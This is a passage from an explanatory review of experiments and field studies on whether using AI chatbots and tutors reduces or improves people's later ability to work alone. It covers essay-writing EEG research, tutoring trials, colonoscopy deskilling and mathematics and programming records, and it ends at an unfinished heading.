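The students who used AI seem to have studied less, reporting an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. After adjusting for study time, Barcaui still finds a disadvantage of 0.65 points out of 10 and concludes that AI did harm beyond reducing study time. That conclusion is shaky because people are poor at remembering how long they worked, and adjusting for a noisy measure removes only part of the effect of time. The study-time statistics are also inconsistent. The averages and spreads imply a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 11, but Barcaui reports 4.9.

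The most famous study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), followed people for four months. Fifty-four people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, 18 in each group, while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG). Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes are linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

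Nearly all of these effects were measured in sessions where people had AI help, and people naturally find it harder to quote an essay that they only partly wrote. Only the fourth session tested how people do once that help is gone. Eighteen people returned for it and swapped conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone and vice versa. Kosmyna and colleagues found that the former ChatGPT users' brain activity and recall had not fully returned to normal, and called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

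Eighteen people in two groups is a very small number for a claim like that. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to reliably detect an effect of medium size. They used a stricter standard than most researchers do, but the last session would be too small by any standard. They raise several other problems:

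- People in the fourth session saw essay topics they had written on before. Familiarity alone could change their brain activity, and no group carried on with its old tool for comparison.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 separate analyses on pairs of electrodes and did not make clear how they corrected for this. Without any correction, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results by chance.
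- In one part of the paper, the people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had just started using it. In the discussion it is the other way round.
- Search-engine users quoted their essays as well as people without tools did, although they too had handed over part of the work.

Stanković and colleagues also point out that weaker connectivity could come from lower motivation or a shift in attention. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's problems are conceptual as well as technical. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025), outside scientists had already warned against overinterpreting the study.

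Kosmyna and colleagues were more careful than much of the coverage. They call their conclusions preliminary on the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, and in a FAQ they ask journalists not to use words like "dumb" or "brain rot". Their study is a reasonable first look at what happens in the brain while people write with a chatbot, but it provides very little evidence about what happens to them afterwards.

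### Three explanations

Together, the stronger experiments suggest that people who practise with a chatbot that gives answers do somewhat worse on a similar task soon afterwards than people who practise alone. Some other trials, however, have found gains. When a loss does occur, it has at least three possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the AI group missed some practice. This fits most of the results without assuming that AI changed how anyone reasons. The Turkish students who could copy their answers fell behind, while those who had to work for them lost nothing measurable. In Barcaui's study, the AI group spent fewer hours studying. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of a practice problem. The control group had either solved it by hand or got it wrong and seen the solution, while the AI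 group could have got the answer from the sidebar without reading the question. Missed practice could also explain why software developers who learned a new library with AI scored lower on a quiz.

Ten minutes of practice could make a real difference even to adults who learned fractions at school. Many of them probably hadn't divided one fraction by another in years, and a rusty skill can come back quickly with a little use. The reading result is harder to explain this way, since five short passages are not much practice for someone who reads every day. But the questions all followed the same pattern, so people may have got better at that kind of question without getting better at reading.

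People might also do worse because they try less hard once they lose a convenience. Somebody who has just been given a dozen answers must now do the same work alone for no extra pay. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. The higher skip rates in two of their experiments support this, but the repeated fraction experiment, which was larger and better controlled, found no clear difference.

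The groups' instructions may also have contributed. In that experiment, the control group was told to use pen and paper and take their time, while the AI group was told they could ask the assistant for hints, answers or solutions. The control group was therefore already working with pen and paper when the AI group lost the assistant.

Two results suggest that low motivation doesn't fully explain why people do worse. The Turkish exam counted towards students' grades, but the loss was about as large as among adults with nothing at stake. In the puzzle experiment, where every correct solution earned money, people who had had cheap help took 20 seconds longer but were just as accurate. People who have given up don't usually spend extra time getting the right answer, so these participants seem more likely to have been trying but out of practice.

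The most worrying explanation is that using AI changes how people reason in general. Liu and colleagues lean toward this explanation when they describe reduced persistence as "a general consequence of AI-assisted problem solving", because they found it in both arithmetic and reading. But they tested people who had AI for fractions only on fractions, and people who had it for reading only on reading, so both results show near transfer. The Turkish exam problems were likewise close copies of the practice problems, and Wu and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle throughout.

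None of these experiments tested far transfer, so they can't show whether AI weakens reasoning in general. Most of them also involved less than an hour of AI use, which is a short time in which to change how an adult thinks.

### How to tell them apart

A single experiment with more groups could separate the three explanations fairly well. Besides people who practise with AI and people who practise alone, it would need a group that spends the time on something unrelated, such as watching a video. None of the experiments above had such a group. If AI users do as well as people who watched a video, missed practice is enough to explain the gap. If they do worse, using AI has made them perform worse in some way beyond the missed practice.

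Another group could practise with a printed answer key and then work without it. This would show whether any source of ready-made answers has the same effect as AI.

The test would then need to include a task that nobody had practised, and a random half of the people would earn money for right answers. The explanations predict different results for the AI group:

| | Missed practice | Lower motivation | Changed reasoning |
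|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people who didn't practise | About the same | Worse | Worse |
| On an unrelated task, compared with people who practised alone | No gap | Gap | Gap |
| When right answers earn money | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| A month later | Gap may shrink as everyone forgets | Gap disappears | Gap stays |

Real results would be messier than this, since more than one explanation can be true at once. Money may not restore the motivation of someone who is tired or annoyed. A person who gives up easily will also practise less, so a brief loss of motivation could turn into a lasting lack of skill.

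Existing experiments provide the least evidence about the last row of the table. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested undergraduates without AI both immediately and a week later, so we can see whether a difference lasts. But the first test gives everyone some practice without AI, which may narrow the gap on the second. Researchers can avoid this by testing some people only at the later date, though this requires recruiting more people.

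## When does AI help leave people better at working alone?

In the spring of 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing, topics most of them barely knew. The students also had to write an essay of about 500 words on their topic. In each time slot, the researchers picked one of two computer labs at random and allowed AI there, with ChatGPT open in a browser tab. Students in the other lab had Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI or notes. A week later they answered ten new questions and wrote another essay, again without help. The students who had been allowed AI did better on both tests.

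### A small gain that lasted a week

The estimates changed between versions of the paper, although the students and tests were the same. In March 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 0.25 standard deviations on the first test and 0.27 a week later, so the benefit did not seem to fade. In the October version, they reported gains of 0.28 and 0.21. In percentage points, the October gains are 7.2 and 3.9, so nearly half of the early advantage had gone within a week. On a ten-question test, 3.9 points is about four-tenths of a question.

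These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The standard errors in the July version imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.02 to 0.51 for the first test and 0.03 to 0.50 for the second. AI access probably helped these students, but it may have helped them very little.

Cheating may also explain some of the immediate gain. Contractor and Reyes estimate that it could account for up to a third. About 17% of the students from the AI labs broke the rules on the first test, according to proctors' records or their own admission, compared with 5% of the others. Cheating is less of a concern for the second session, when a detector flagged no more AI-written text in the AI-lab students' essays than in the control group's.

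Contractor and Reyes think AI helped partly by changing how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with AI spent 5.3 percentage points less of that time writing and 4.4 percentage points more of it reading and searching for information, or only about a minute and a half more. The control group's scores rose by about 26 points over the session. Even if that whole rise came from the 15 minutes or so they spent reading and searching, another minute and a half would add less than 3 points. So the shift in time can probably explain some of the gain from AI, but not most.

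Better explanations may account for the rest. More than half of the students in the AI labs asked ChatGPT to explain something. One student got an overview of blockchain and then asked, "What does proposing a new block mean?", which is hard to look up if you don't yet know the vocabulary.

Other students had ChatGPT write for them. Graders rated their first essays highly, but the students had lost this advantage when they wrote alone a week later. This fits the idea that students learn from AI's explanations but not from having it write for them. The evidence is thin, though, because students chose how to use the AI and the groups depend on how researchers sort their conversations. In July, Contractor and Reyes classed 32% of AI users as having the AI do the work for them. In October, they classed 9% that way, or roughly seven of about 75 students, and put many more in a mixed group.

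The experiment also held study time almost constant. Students could not leave until 50 minutes into the session, so they gained little by finishing early. Outside a laboratory, people often use AI to finish early. In Barcaui's Brazilian experiment, for example, the ChatGPT group reported studying for much less time than the other group and later remembered less. Both results could be right if AI makes an hour of study more productive but also leads people to study for fewer hours.

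### What would the students have done without the tutor?

A tutor can look effective simply because its pupils are studying while the comparison group isn't. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions modelled on the GRE, an exam that many graduate schools use for admission. Students took a 27-question test, then spent an hour chatting with one of 13 AI tutors, working with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the exam. The AI tutors planned a lesson around each student's mistakes and set practice problems. Everyone then took a new 27-question test alone.

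Students who spent an hour with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who spent it watching irrelevant videos (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), or between one and two more questions right. The experiments that found losses had no such video group. This trial had no group that practised alone, so a student with a book of practice questions might have gained just as much.

The comparison with human tutors is more demanding, because both groups had an hour of teaching. Students with AI tutors gained 0.6 points less than those with human tutors, well within the roughly 4-point margin that Northcutt and colleagues had set for equivalence. When the subjects were analyzed separately, the mathematics results met that standard but the verbal results did not.

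The AI tutors in that trial were general-purpose models with fairly loose instructions. Other researchers have tested tutors built to guide students rather than answer for them:

| Trial | Comparison group | Difference for students with the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, UK schools | Human tutors | +5.5 points on new problems |
| Mathematics, Sierra Leone | Usual lessons | +0.26 standard deviations |
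| Programming, Munich | Same exercise without AI | −0.07 standard deviations |
| Mathematics, Turkey | Practice with textbooks | −0.01 standard deviations |

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the British trial, which tested a model that Google had tuned for teaching, with human tutors supervising it. Students who had chatted with the model solved 66.2% of new problems in the topics that followed, compared with 60.7% for students who had chatted with human tutors alone. Only 165 students took part. The result suggests that this AI tutored about as well as a person, but it can't show how much either kind of tutoring helped.

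Contractor and Reyes describe trials in Sierra Leone and Munich in their survey. In Sierra Leone, 48 classes either carried on as usual or used the guided-learning mode of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. This trial is probably the best evidence for a guiding tutor, because it covered 1,763 pupils and the AI lessons replaced ordinary ones instead of adding to them. In Munich, students did a 90-minute programming exercise with a structured tutor called Iris, with ChatGPT or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the control group. The researchers had to exclude nearly 40% of the randomised students, which could hide an effect in either direction.

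Bastani's GPT Tutor, in the Turkish row, left students about where practising alone would have left them, as Iris did. A guiding tutor therefore seems fairly good at preventing a loss, but it is less certain whether it helps more than the same amount of ordinary practice. *StudentBench* can't answer that question, and the one clear gain in the table came from comparing the tutor with whatever teaching the schools already had.

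A physics trial set a tougher comparison for a purpose-built AI tutor by testing it against active-learning classes, which are meant to make students think. According to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), undergraduates learned more from the tutor. But this was an immediate gain, and it may shrink over time, as the one at Middlebury did.

### How much help to give

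Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, varied how much of the solution the AI revealed. They used the same ordering puzzles as the experiment on the price of help, and people again worked alone before and after the phase with help. One group could ask to see the correct position of one object in each puzzle, another could ask for three, and a third had no help. The help was always accurate, and each request took a fifth of a point off the score for a correctly solved puzzle.

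In the last phase, people who had been able to see three objects did about as well as those who had never had help. Those who had been able to see only one did somewhat worse, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. Wu and colleagues suggest that a weak hint breaks people's concentration without saving them much work. Sometimes the hint only repeated information they already had from a clue.

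They also report that the stronger help widened the gap between quick and slow solvers. Among people who'd had it, the initially faster half ended up placing 5.2 objects correctly per minute and the slower half 2.6. Among those without AI, the figures were 4.8 and 3.4. If this holds up, the same assistant could help strong learners and hold back weak ones. But each half contained only about 20 people, and the researchers tested each gap separately for significance, which doesn't establish that one gap is larger.

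All of these comparisons start from random assignment, but the study's most striking numbers come from matching participants. Wu and colleagues matched heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, with non-users who had been equally fast and accurate at the start. The heavy users later took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 objects correctly, while the non-users took 78 seconds and placed 5.0. Light users did about as well as their own matches.

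Heavy use may not have caused the worse performance, because eight minutes of puzzles can't establish whether two people are equally patient or interested. Someone who got bored halfway through would probably ask for more help and also do worse at the end. There were also only 24 heavy users. A better test would be to randomly assign people a limit on how often they could ask for help.

### Help at the start or at the end

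Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 adults to imagine they sat on a city council. A company that had contaminated the town's water was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and had to write an essay defending their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them 10 or 30 minutes and access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot had all seven documents. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments.

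| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

Zhi and colleagues conclude that having AI from the start improves critical thinking under time pressure and impairs it when people have time to think. The effect of access clearly depended on the time available. But people with early or continuous access did not differ significantly from people with no chatbot under either time limit, so the essays are weak evidence that AI helped or hurt.

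The essay scores also mostly measure an effect with AI, since everyone in the chatbot groups had the chatbot for some of their writing time. Only the later questions, answered without the chatbot, measured an effect after AI. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout could summarise about one document fewer from memory than those who never had it, a significant difference. The chatbot users may have forgotten more or read less in the first place.

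All four groups scored about the same on true-or-false questions about the documents, from 55% to 59%. That is not far above guessing, so the questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference in understanding.

A trial in Berlin, which Contractor and Reyes also describe, doesn't fit the rule that people should try on their own first, which many teachers would draw from the 30-minute results. Fischer and colleagues had 334 university students study two extracts from an economics textbook. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some had it only after ten minutes of reading alone, and others had just the textbook. On an exam without AI, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Those who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trying first may make more sense for practice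 problems, where students learn by making the attempt, than for a hard text, where a student who gets stuck on the first page may stay stuck.

### Better programs, and programmers who are no better

Programming is the clearest example of why effects on output and learning need separate measures. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies from before 2026, using Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

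AI raised programmers' output, measured by speed or the amount of code they contributed, by 0.33 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). Nearly all of this came from laboratory experiments, where the gain was 0.73. In open-source projects it was close to zero. The estimate for learning, measured by exam scores, was 0.14 (interval −0.18 to 0.47).

That 0.14 is an average across two kinds of exam. In three of the ten studies of learning, the AI group could still use AI in the exam, and their advantage was 0.76. In the other seven, nobody could use it, and the difference was −0.06 (interval −0.36 to 0.24). The 0.76 measures performance with AI, even though it comes from what looks like a test of learning. A claim that AI improved students' exam results is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they could use it in the exam.

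The interval around the −0.06 estimate is wide enough to include both the loss among the Turkish pupils who used ordinary GPT-4 and the gain at Middlebury, so the estimate does not show that AI makes no difference to learning. Only four of the ten studies were experiments, and selection may have affected the rest. Still, the estimate is evidence against the idea that people who produce more code with AI will learn more programming in the process.

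### Why the gains and the losses can both be real

Contractor and Reyes pooled their own results with those of 13 other trials, all of which tested people without AI, and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The estimates range from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.86, so the average is less useful than looking at what the AI did in each trial.

The trials differ most in whether the person or the AI did the step that the later test required. In Liu's fraction experiments and the Turkish classrooms, the AI could do the same kind of problem that people later faced alone. At Middlebury, the AI could draft an essay, but the test covered the reading, which students still had to learn themselves. In the GRE trial, students worked through practice problems during the tutoring. The practice account predicts this pattern, because people miss practice only in what the AI does for them.

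The Middlebury students who had ChatGPT write for them did not fall measurably behind in writing, though by the same logic they should have. One essay is probably too little practice to matter to people who write essays all year.

People's goals also matter. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and correct answers earned them tickets in a cash lottery. Liu's participants had no such reason to learn from the practice problems. But a reason to learn isn't enough on its own, since many of the Turkish pupils copied even though the exam counted towards their grades.

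The form of help can change the result even within one trial. In another experiment from the same survey, Hou and colleagues gave some undergraduates an AI assistant to review construction engineering material. Students who also had a structured method for prompting it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students with only lecture slides. Students who had the AI without the method scored 0.09 higher. The trial had only 95 students, so 0.86 is probably too high, but students' own choices about how to use the AI can't explain the difference, because the researchers made those choices.

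The evidence is less clear on who benefits most. At Middlebury, the quarter of students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing. In another experiment, which Contractor and Reyes cite, senior patent lawyers drafted better on their own after using an AI assistant, but junior lawyers did not. Both results suggest that people need some prior knowledge to learn from what an AI gives them. But a third study, also cited by Contractor and Reyes, found that adults with less education kept some of their gains once the AI was gone, so this is not a reliable rule.

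Delaying the test longer does not consistently turn gains into losses. The Middlebury advantage shrank over a week. Among 69 young novice programmers, those who had practised with AI did no better than the others on an immediate test but seemed to be ahead a week later. Barcaui, however, found a loss on a test given after 45 days.

Finally, the gains and losses often involve different kinds of learning. An explanation can teach someone a fact or a concept in a minute, and the Middlebury tests mostly covered this kind of knowledge. Learning to add fractions or write a program takes repeated practice, which a ready-made answer removes. The GRE results show that AI can also help people get better at solving problems, but only on new questions of the kinds they had just studied (near transfer).

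Very few studies have tested whether guided use of AI improves general reasoning. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) had students use ChatGPT as a "thinking partner" throughout a statistics course. Students had to think about a problem alone, discuss it with the AI and then report what had changed in their thinking. By the end of the semester they knew more statistics, which the course itself could explain, but their scores on a standard test of critical thinking had not changed. The study had only 14 students and no control group, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in critical thinking.

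## What can surveys and field records show when AI use was not randomised?

Few experiments on AI have followed people for more than a few months, but many people have used chatbots at work or school for years. Surveys and field records can cover those years, though they are prone to selection bias because people usually decided for themselves whether to use AI.

### Surveys of people who use AI

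Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that greater confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking. Riva and colleagues add that people with more confidence in themselves reported more critical thinking.

A survey link between trusting AI and thinking less may fairly describe how people work with AI, but it doesn't show that the trust made them think less. Someone who asks a chatbot to reformat a table has good reason to trust the result and little to think about, so an easy task could lead them to report both high trust and little thinking. The workers also rated their own thinking, and only for work they did with AI, so their answers don't show how well they would have done the same work alone.

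Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and linked frequent AI use to lower critical-thinking scores. The journal has since corrected the paper. People who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more, and this alone could produce a sizeable gap. Suppose that half of all adults enjoy hard thinking and average 70 on a test, that the other half dislike it and average 50, and that AI has no effect on anyone. If 30% of the first half and 70% of the second half use AI often, a survey would find that frequent users average 56 and everyone else 64, an 8-point gap that AI did not cause.

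According to Margondai and colleagues, Gerlich attributed the link between AI use and scores to cognitive offloading and found the link strongest among the youngest people. To test an explanation like this, researchers check whether the link shrinks when they compare people who offload equally. But the link would also shrink if people who dislike hard thinking offload whatever they can, and use AI because it lets them offload more.

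The same problem affects reassuring results. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Using technology may protect against impairment, but people whose memory is failing may also stop using computers.

Surveys can even get the amount of AI use wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI denied using it.

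Scribner and Cole could separate literacy from schooling because some Vai readers had never been to school. The nearest equivalent for AI would be people whose use of it depends little on their own preferences, such as staff at a clinic that installs it for everyone.

### Doctors on days without AI

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland installed a system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the system switched itself on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

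Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In place of random assignment, the comparison is with the same doctors' work a few months earlier. This removes the worry that weaker doctors had chosen to use AI, but not the effects of anything else that changed at the clinics that winter. Margondai and colleagues summarise critics' four main objections.

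**The patients changed.** Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients examined without AI included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Even a drop of ten percentage points in the share of older patients would have lowered detection by only about two points. Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for age group and sex and still found a clear decline in detection. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

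The AI-assisted procedures from the same months strengthen this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the 28.4% they had found without AI in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so detection with AI should have gone up if the later patients were as likely to have adenomas as the earlier ones. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less careful even when using AI, but the drop is also small enough to be chance.

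The study included only nineteen doctors, so a few of them could have had a large influence on the average. All were experienced, so the results are weak evidence about trainees. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 points among the fourteen men, and the men's decline could easily be due to chance. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start tended to fall furthest, as would be expected if a few unusually good months were followed by ordinary ones.

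The study lacks withdrawal times, which measure how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Without them, we can't tell whether the doctors looked as carefully as before and saw less, or hurried. Hurrying would matter just as much to patients, but it would be a change in effort rather than a loss of skill.

**Other measures did not fall significantly.** This is the weakest of the four. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about a fifth, the same proportional drop as in the main measure. The interval for this change only just includes zero. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but doctors found so few that even a large decline could have gone unnoticed.

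van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offered a different interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this becomes dangerous only if clinics don't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

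### What happened in the follow-up studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
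|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, so a fall of up to five points is possible. The smallest fall in the Polish interval is 1.6 points. A modest decline would therefore fit both studies, although they counted different types of growth.

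The final phase came about 17 months after the first, on average, for the less experienced doctors. They were still learning the job, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if people look less carefully while they are used to having help, but recover once it has gone for good. That would mean the Polish doctors were looking less carefully out of habit, not because they had lost skill.

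A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

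### Difference-in-differences

The Polish study compared one set of clinics before and after a change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or a longer-term trend could also explain the fall. Comparing these clinics with others that never installed the AI would help, since the season would affect those too. The first row of the table below contains the rounded Polish figures, and the second row is invented.

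| Clinics | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed AI | 28% | 22% | −6 |
| Did not install AI | 27% | 23% | −4 |

The estimated effect of the AI is the difference between the two changes, −6 − (−4) = −2 points. The other four points of the fall also occurred in the comparison group. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't check this parallel-trends assumption directly, but they can see whether the groups were changing by similar amounts beforehand. The assumption would fail here if, for instance, the end of screening had changed the patients more at one set of clinics than at the other.

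### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian and colleagues used the method to compare kinds of problem instead of groups of people. Their records came from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students were using AI, they should have sped up on word problems but not on graph problems.

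The researchers analyzed 3.2 million attempts at problems made between 2015 and 2025. They estimated how far time on word problems had fallen relative to graph problems eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

| Students | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

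These figures are for the end of the period and come from a model in which the gap grows steadily. A model with a single drop at the start gives a college figure of 10%. The trends before ChatGPT were not quite parallel, because older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems. That drift was in the opposite direction to the later change, so it probably makes the estimates too small.

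To check whether students had become faster because they had got better at word problems, the researchers analysed 12.2 million answers on a placement test that American colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. Time on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6% on unsupervised tests but did not change on supervised ones (interval −3.0% to +3.1%). Students who had become more efficient would have been faster in both settings, so this is good evidence that many were using AI when unsupervised.

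The evidence that students learned less is weaker. The placement test's software assigns some questions without regard to how well a student is doing, and Rismanchian and colleagues had 6,698 supervised answers to these. The odds of a right answer on a word problem (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with an interval from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

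A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer can mean a much smaller fall in the percentage of students who answer correctly. If 80% had been answering correctly, the odds would fall from 4:1 to 3:1, and the percentage would fall to 75%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a column on the study, instead equates the result with a fall from about 80% to 60%, which would cut the odds by more than half.

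Comparing word problems with graph problems rules out many rival explanations, such as weaker school mathematics or a general loss of interest, which should have affected both. Rismanchian and colleagues also argue that only AI could make supervised scores fall and unsupervised scores rise, but two separate causes could produce that pattern. If students had become worse readers, perhaps because of the pandemic, their supervised scores on word problems would fall, while cheating with AI would raise their unsupervised scores. In that case, using AI for practice need not have harmed anyone's learning. However, weaker readers would probably take longer over word problems, and supervised students did not.

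The practice records and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, and neither shows who used AI, so nobody can link a particular student's copied homework to a wrong answer on the test. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, the result fits the Turkish classroom experiment, in which pupils who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 did worse without it. The experiment is better evidence of cause, and the ALEKS records suggest that something similar may be happening outside experiments.

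This comparison will become less useful over time. Newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a web browser, so graph problems may soon be nearly as easy to hand over to AI as word problems.

### Programmers in open practice and in contests without AI

Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on puzzles and enter rated contests from home, unsupervised. They are free to practise with AI. Some users also reach the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Contestants at these finals work under supervision and without AI. Yao (2026) followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 in *When the Scaffold Stays On* and identified those who had reached one of these finals.

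Yao could not see who used AI, so the study relies on a pattern that AI use might produce in someone's practice record. The expected pattern is that people who submit AI-written programs solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections after a failure.

Yao first used a difference-in-differences comparison of people who entered rated contests before 2019 and people who entered after June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared. Among the earlier entrants, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 42.9% before ChatGPT to 45.0% after it. Among the later entrants, it rose from 41.4% to 45.6%, which is 2.1 percentage points more (4.2 − 2.1). This difference grows to 5.9 points when Yao follows the same users over time and allows for how much they practised.

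However, there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused this change. Practice did not shift suddenly when ChatGPT came out. People who started between 2019 and mid-2021, before either tool existed, looked much like later entrants at the same stage of their careers. The gap between the earliest and latest entrants was also close to zero on the easiest problems, which AI is most likely to solve on the first try. Yao therefore describes how practice changed without attributing the change to AI.

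Yao then looked at how much people's contest ratings had risen since ChatGPT's release. The average gain was about 300 points. Among 5,283 users who had not reached the finals, those whose AI-like pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer points on average. Among 1,407 users who had reached the finals, there was no clear link between the pattern and rating gains.

In the ICPC itself, the link was reversed for people who had started competing after Copilot. The more their practice had moved towards the AI-like pattern, the more problems their teams solved. The effect was small, at about 0.16 extra problems per standard deviation (relative to the earliest entrants), while teams solved 4.8 on average. The estimate also comes from only 67 people, each of whom shared a score with two teammates.

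Yao suggests that some programmers let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better. The qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, would then filter out the first group. An AI-like pattern would mostly indicate lost practice in the open pool, but among finalists it would indicate that AI had improved their practice.

This would explain all the results, and it fits the experiments in which copying answers and asking for explanations had different effects. But reaching the finals is a poor substitute for random assignment, because finalists are already more skilled and many have coaches and teammates. The contrast between finalists and others in the open pool is also fragile. It was barely significant (p = 0.048), it weakened when Yao left quick corrections out of the pattern, and finalists were more likely to drop out of the analysis because they had stopped practising.

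Another problem with the Codeforces ratings is that people can use AI during the rated contests. The site introduced a rule against this in September 2024 but can't enforce it. A smaller rating gain might therefore mean that someone learned less, or only that others made better use of AI during the contests. The ICPC result avoids this problem because contestants have no AI at the finals.

### Field records that show gains

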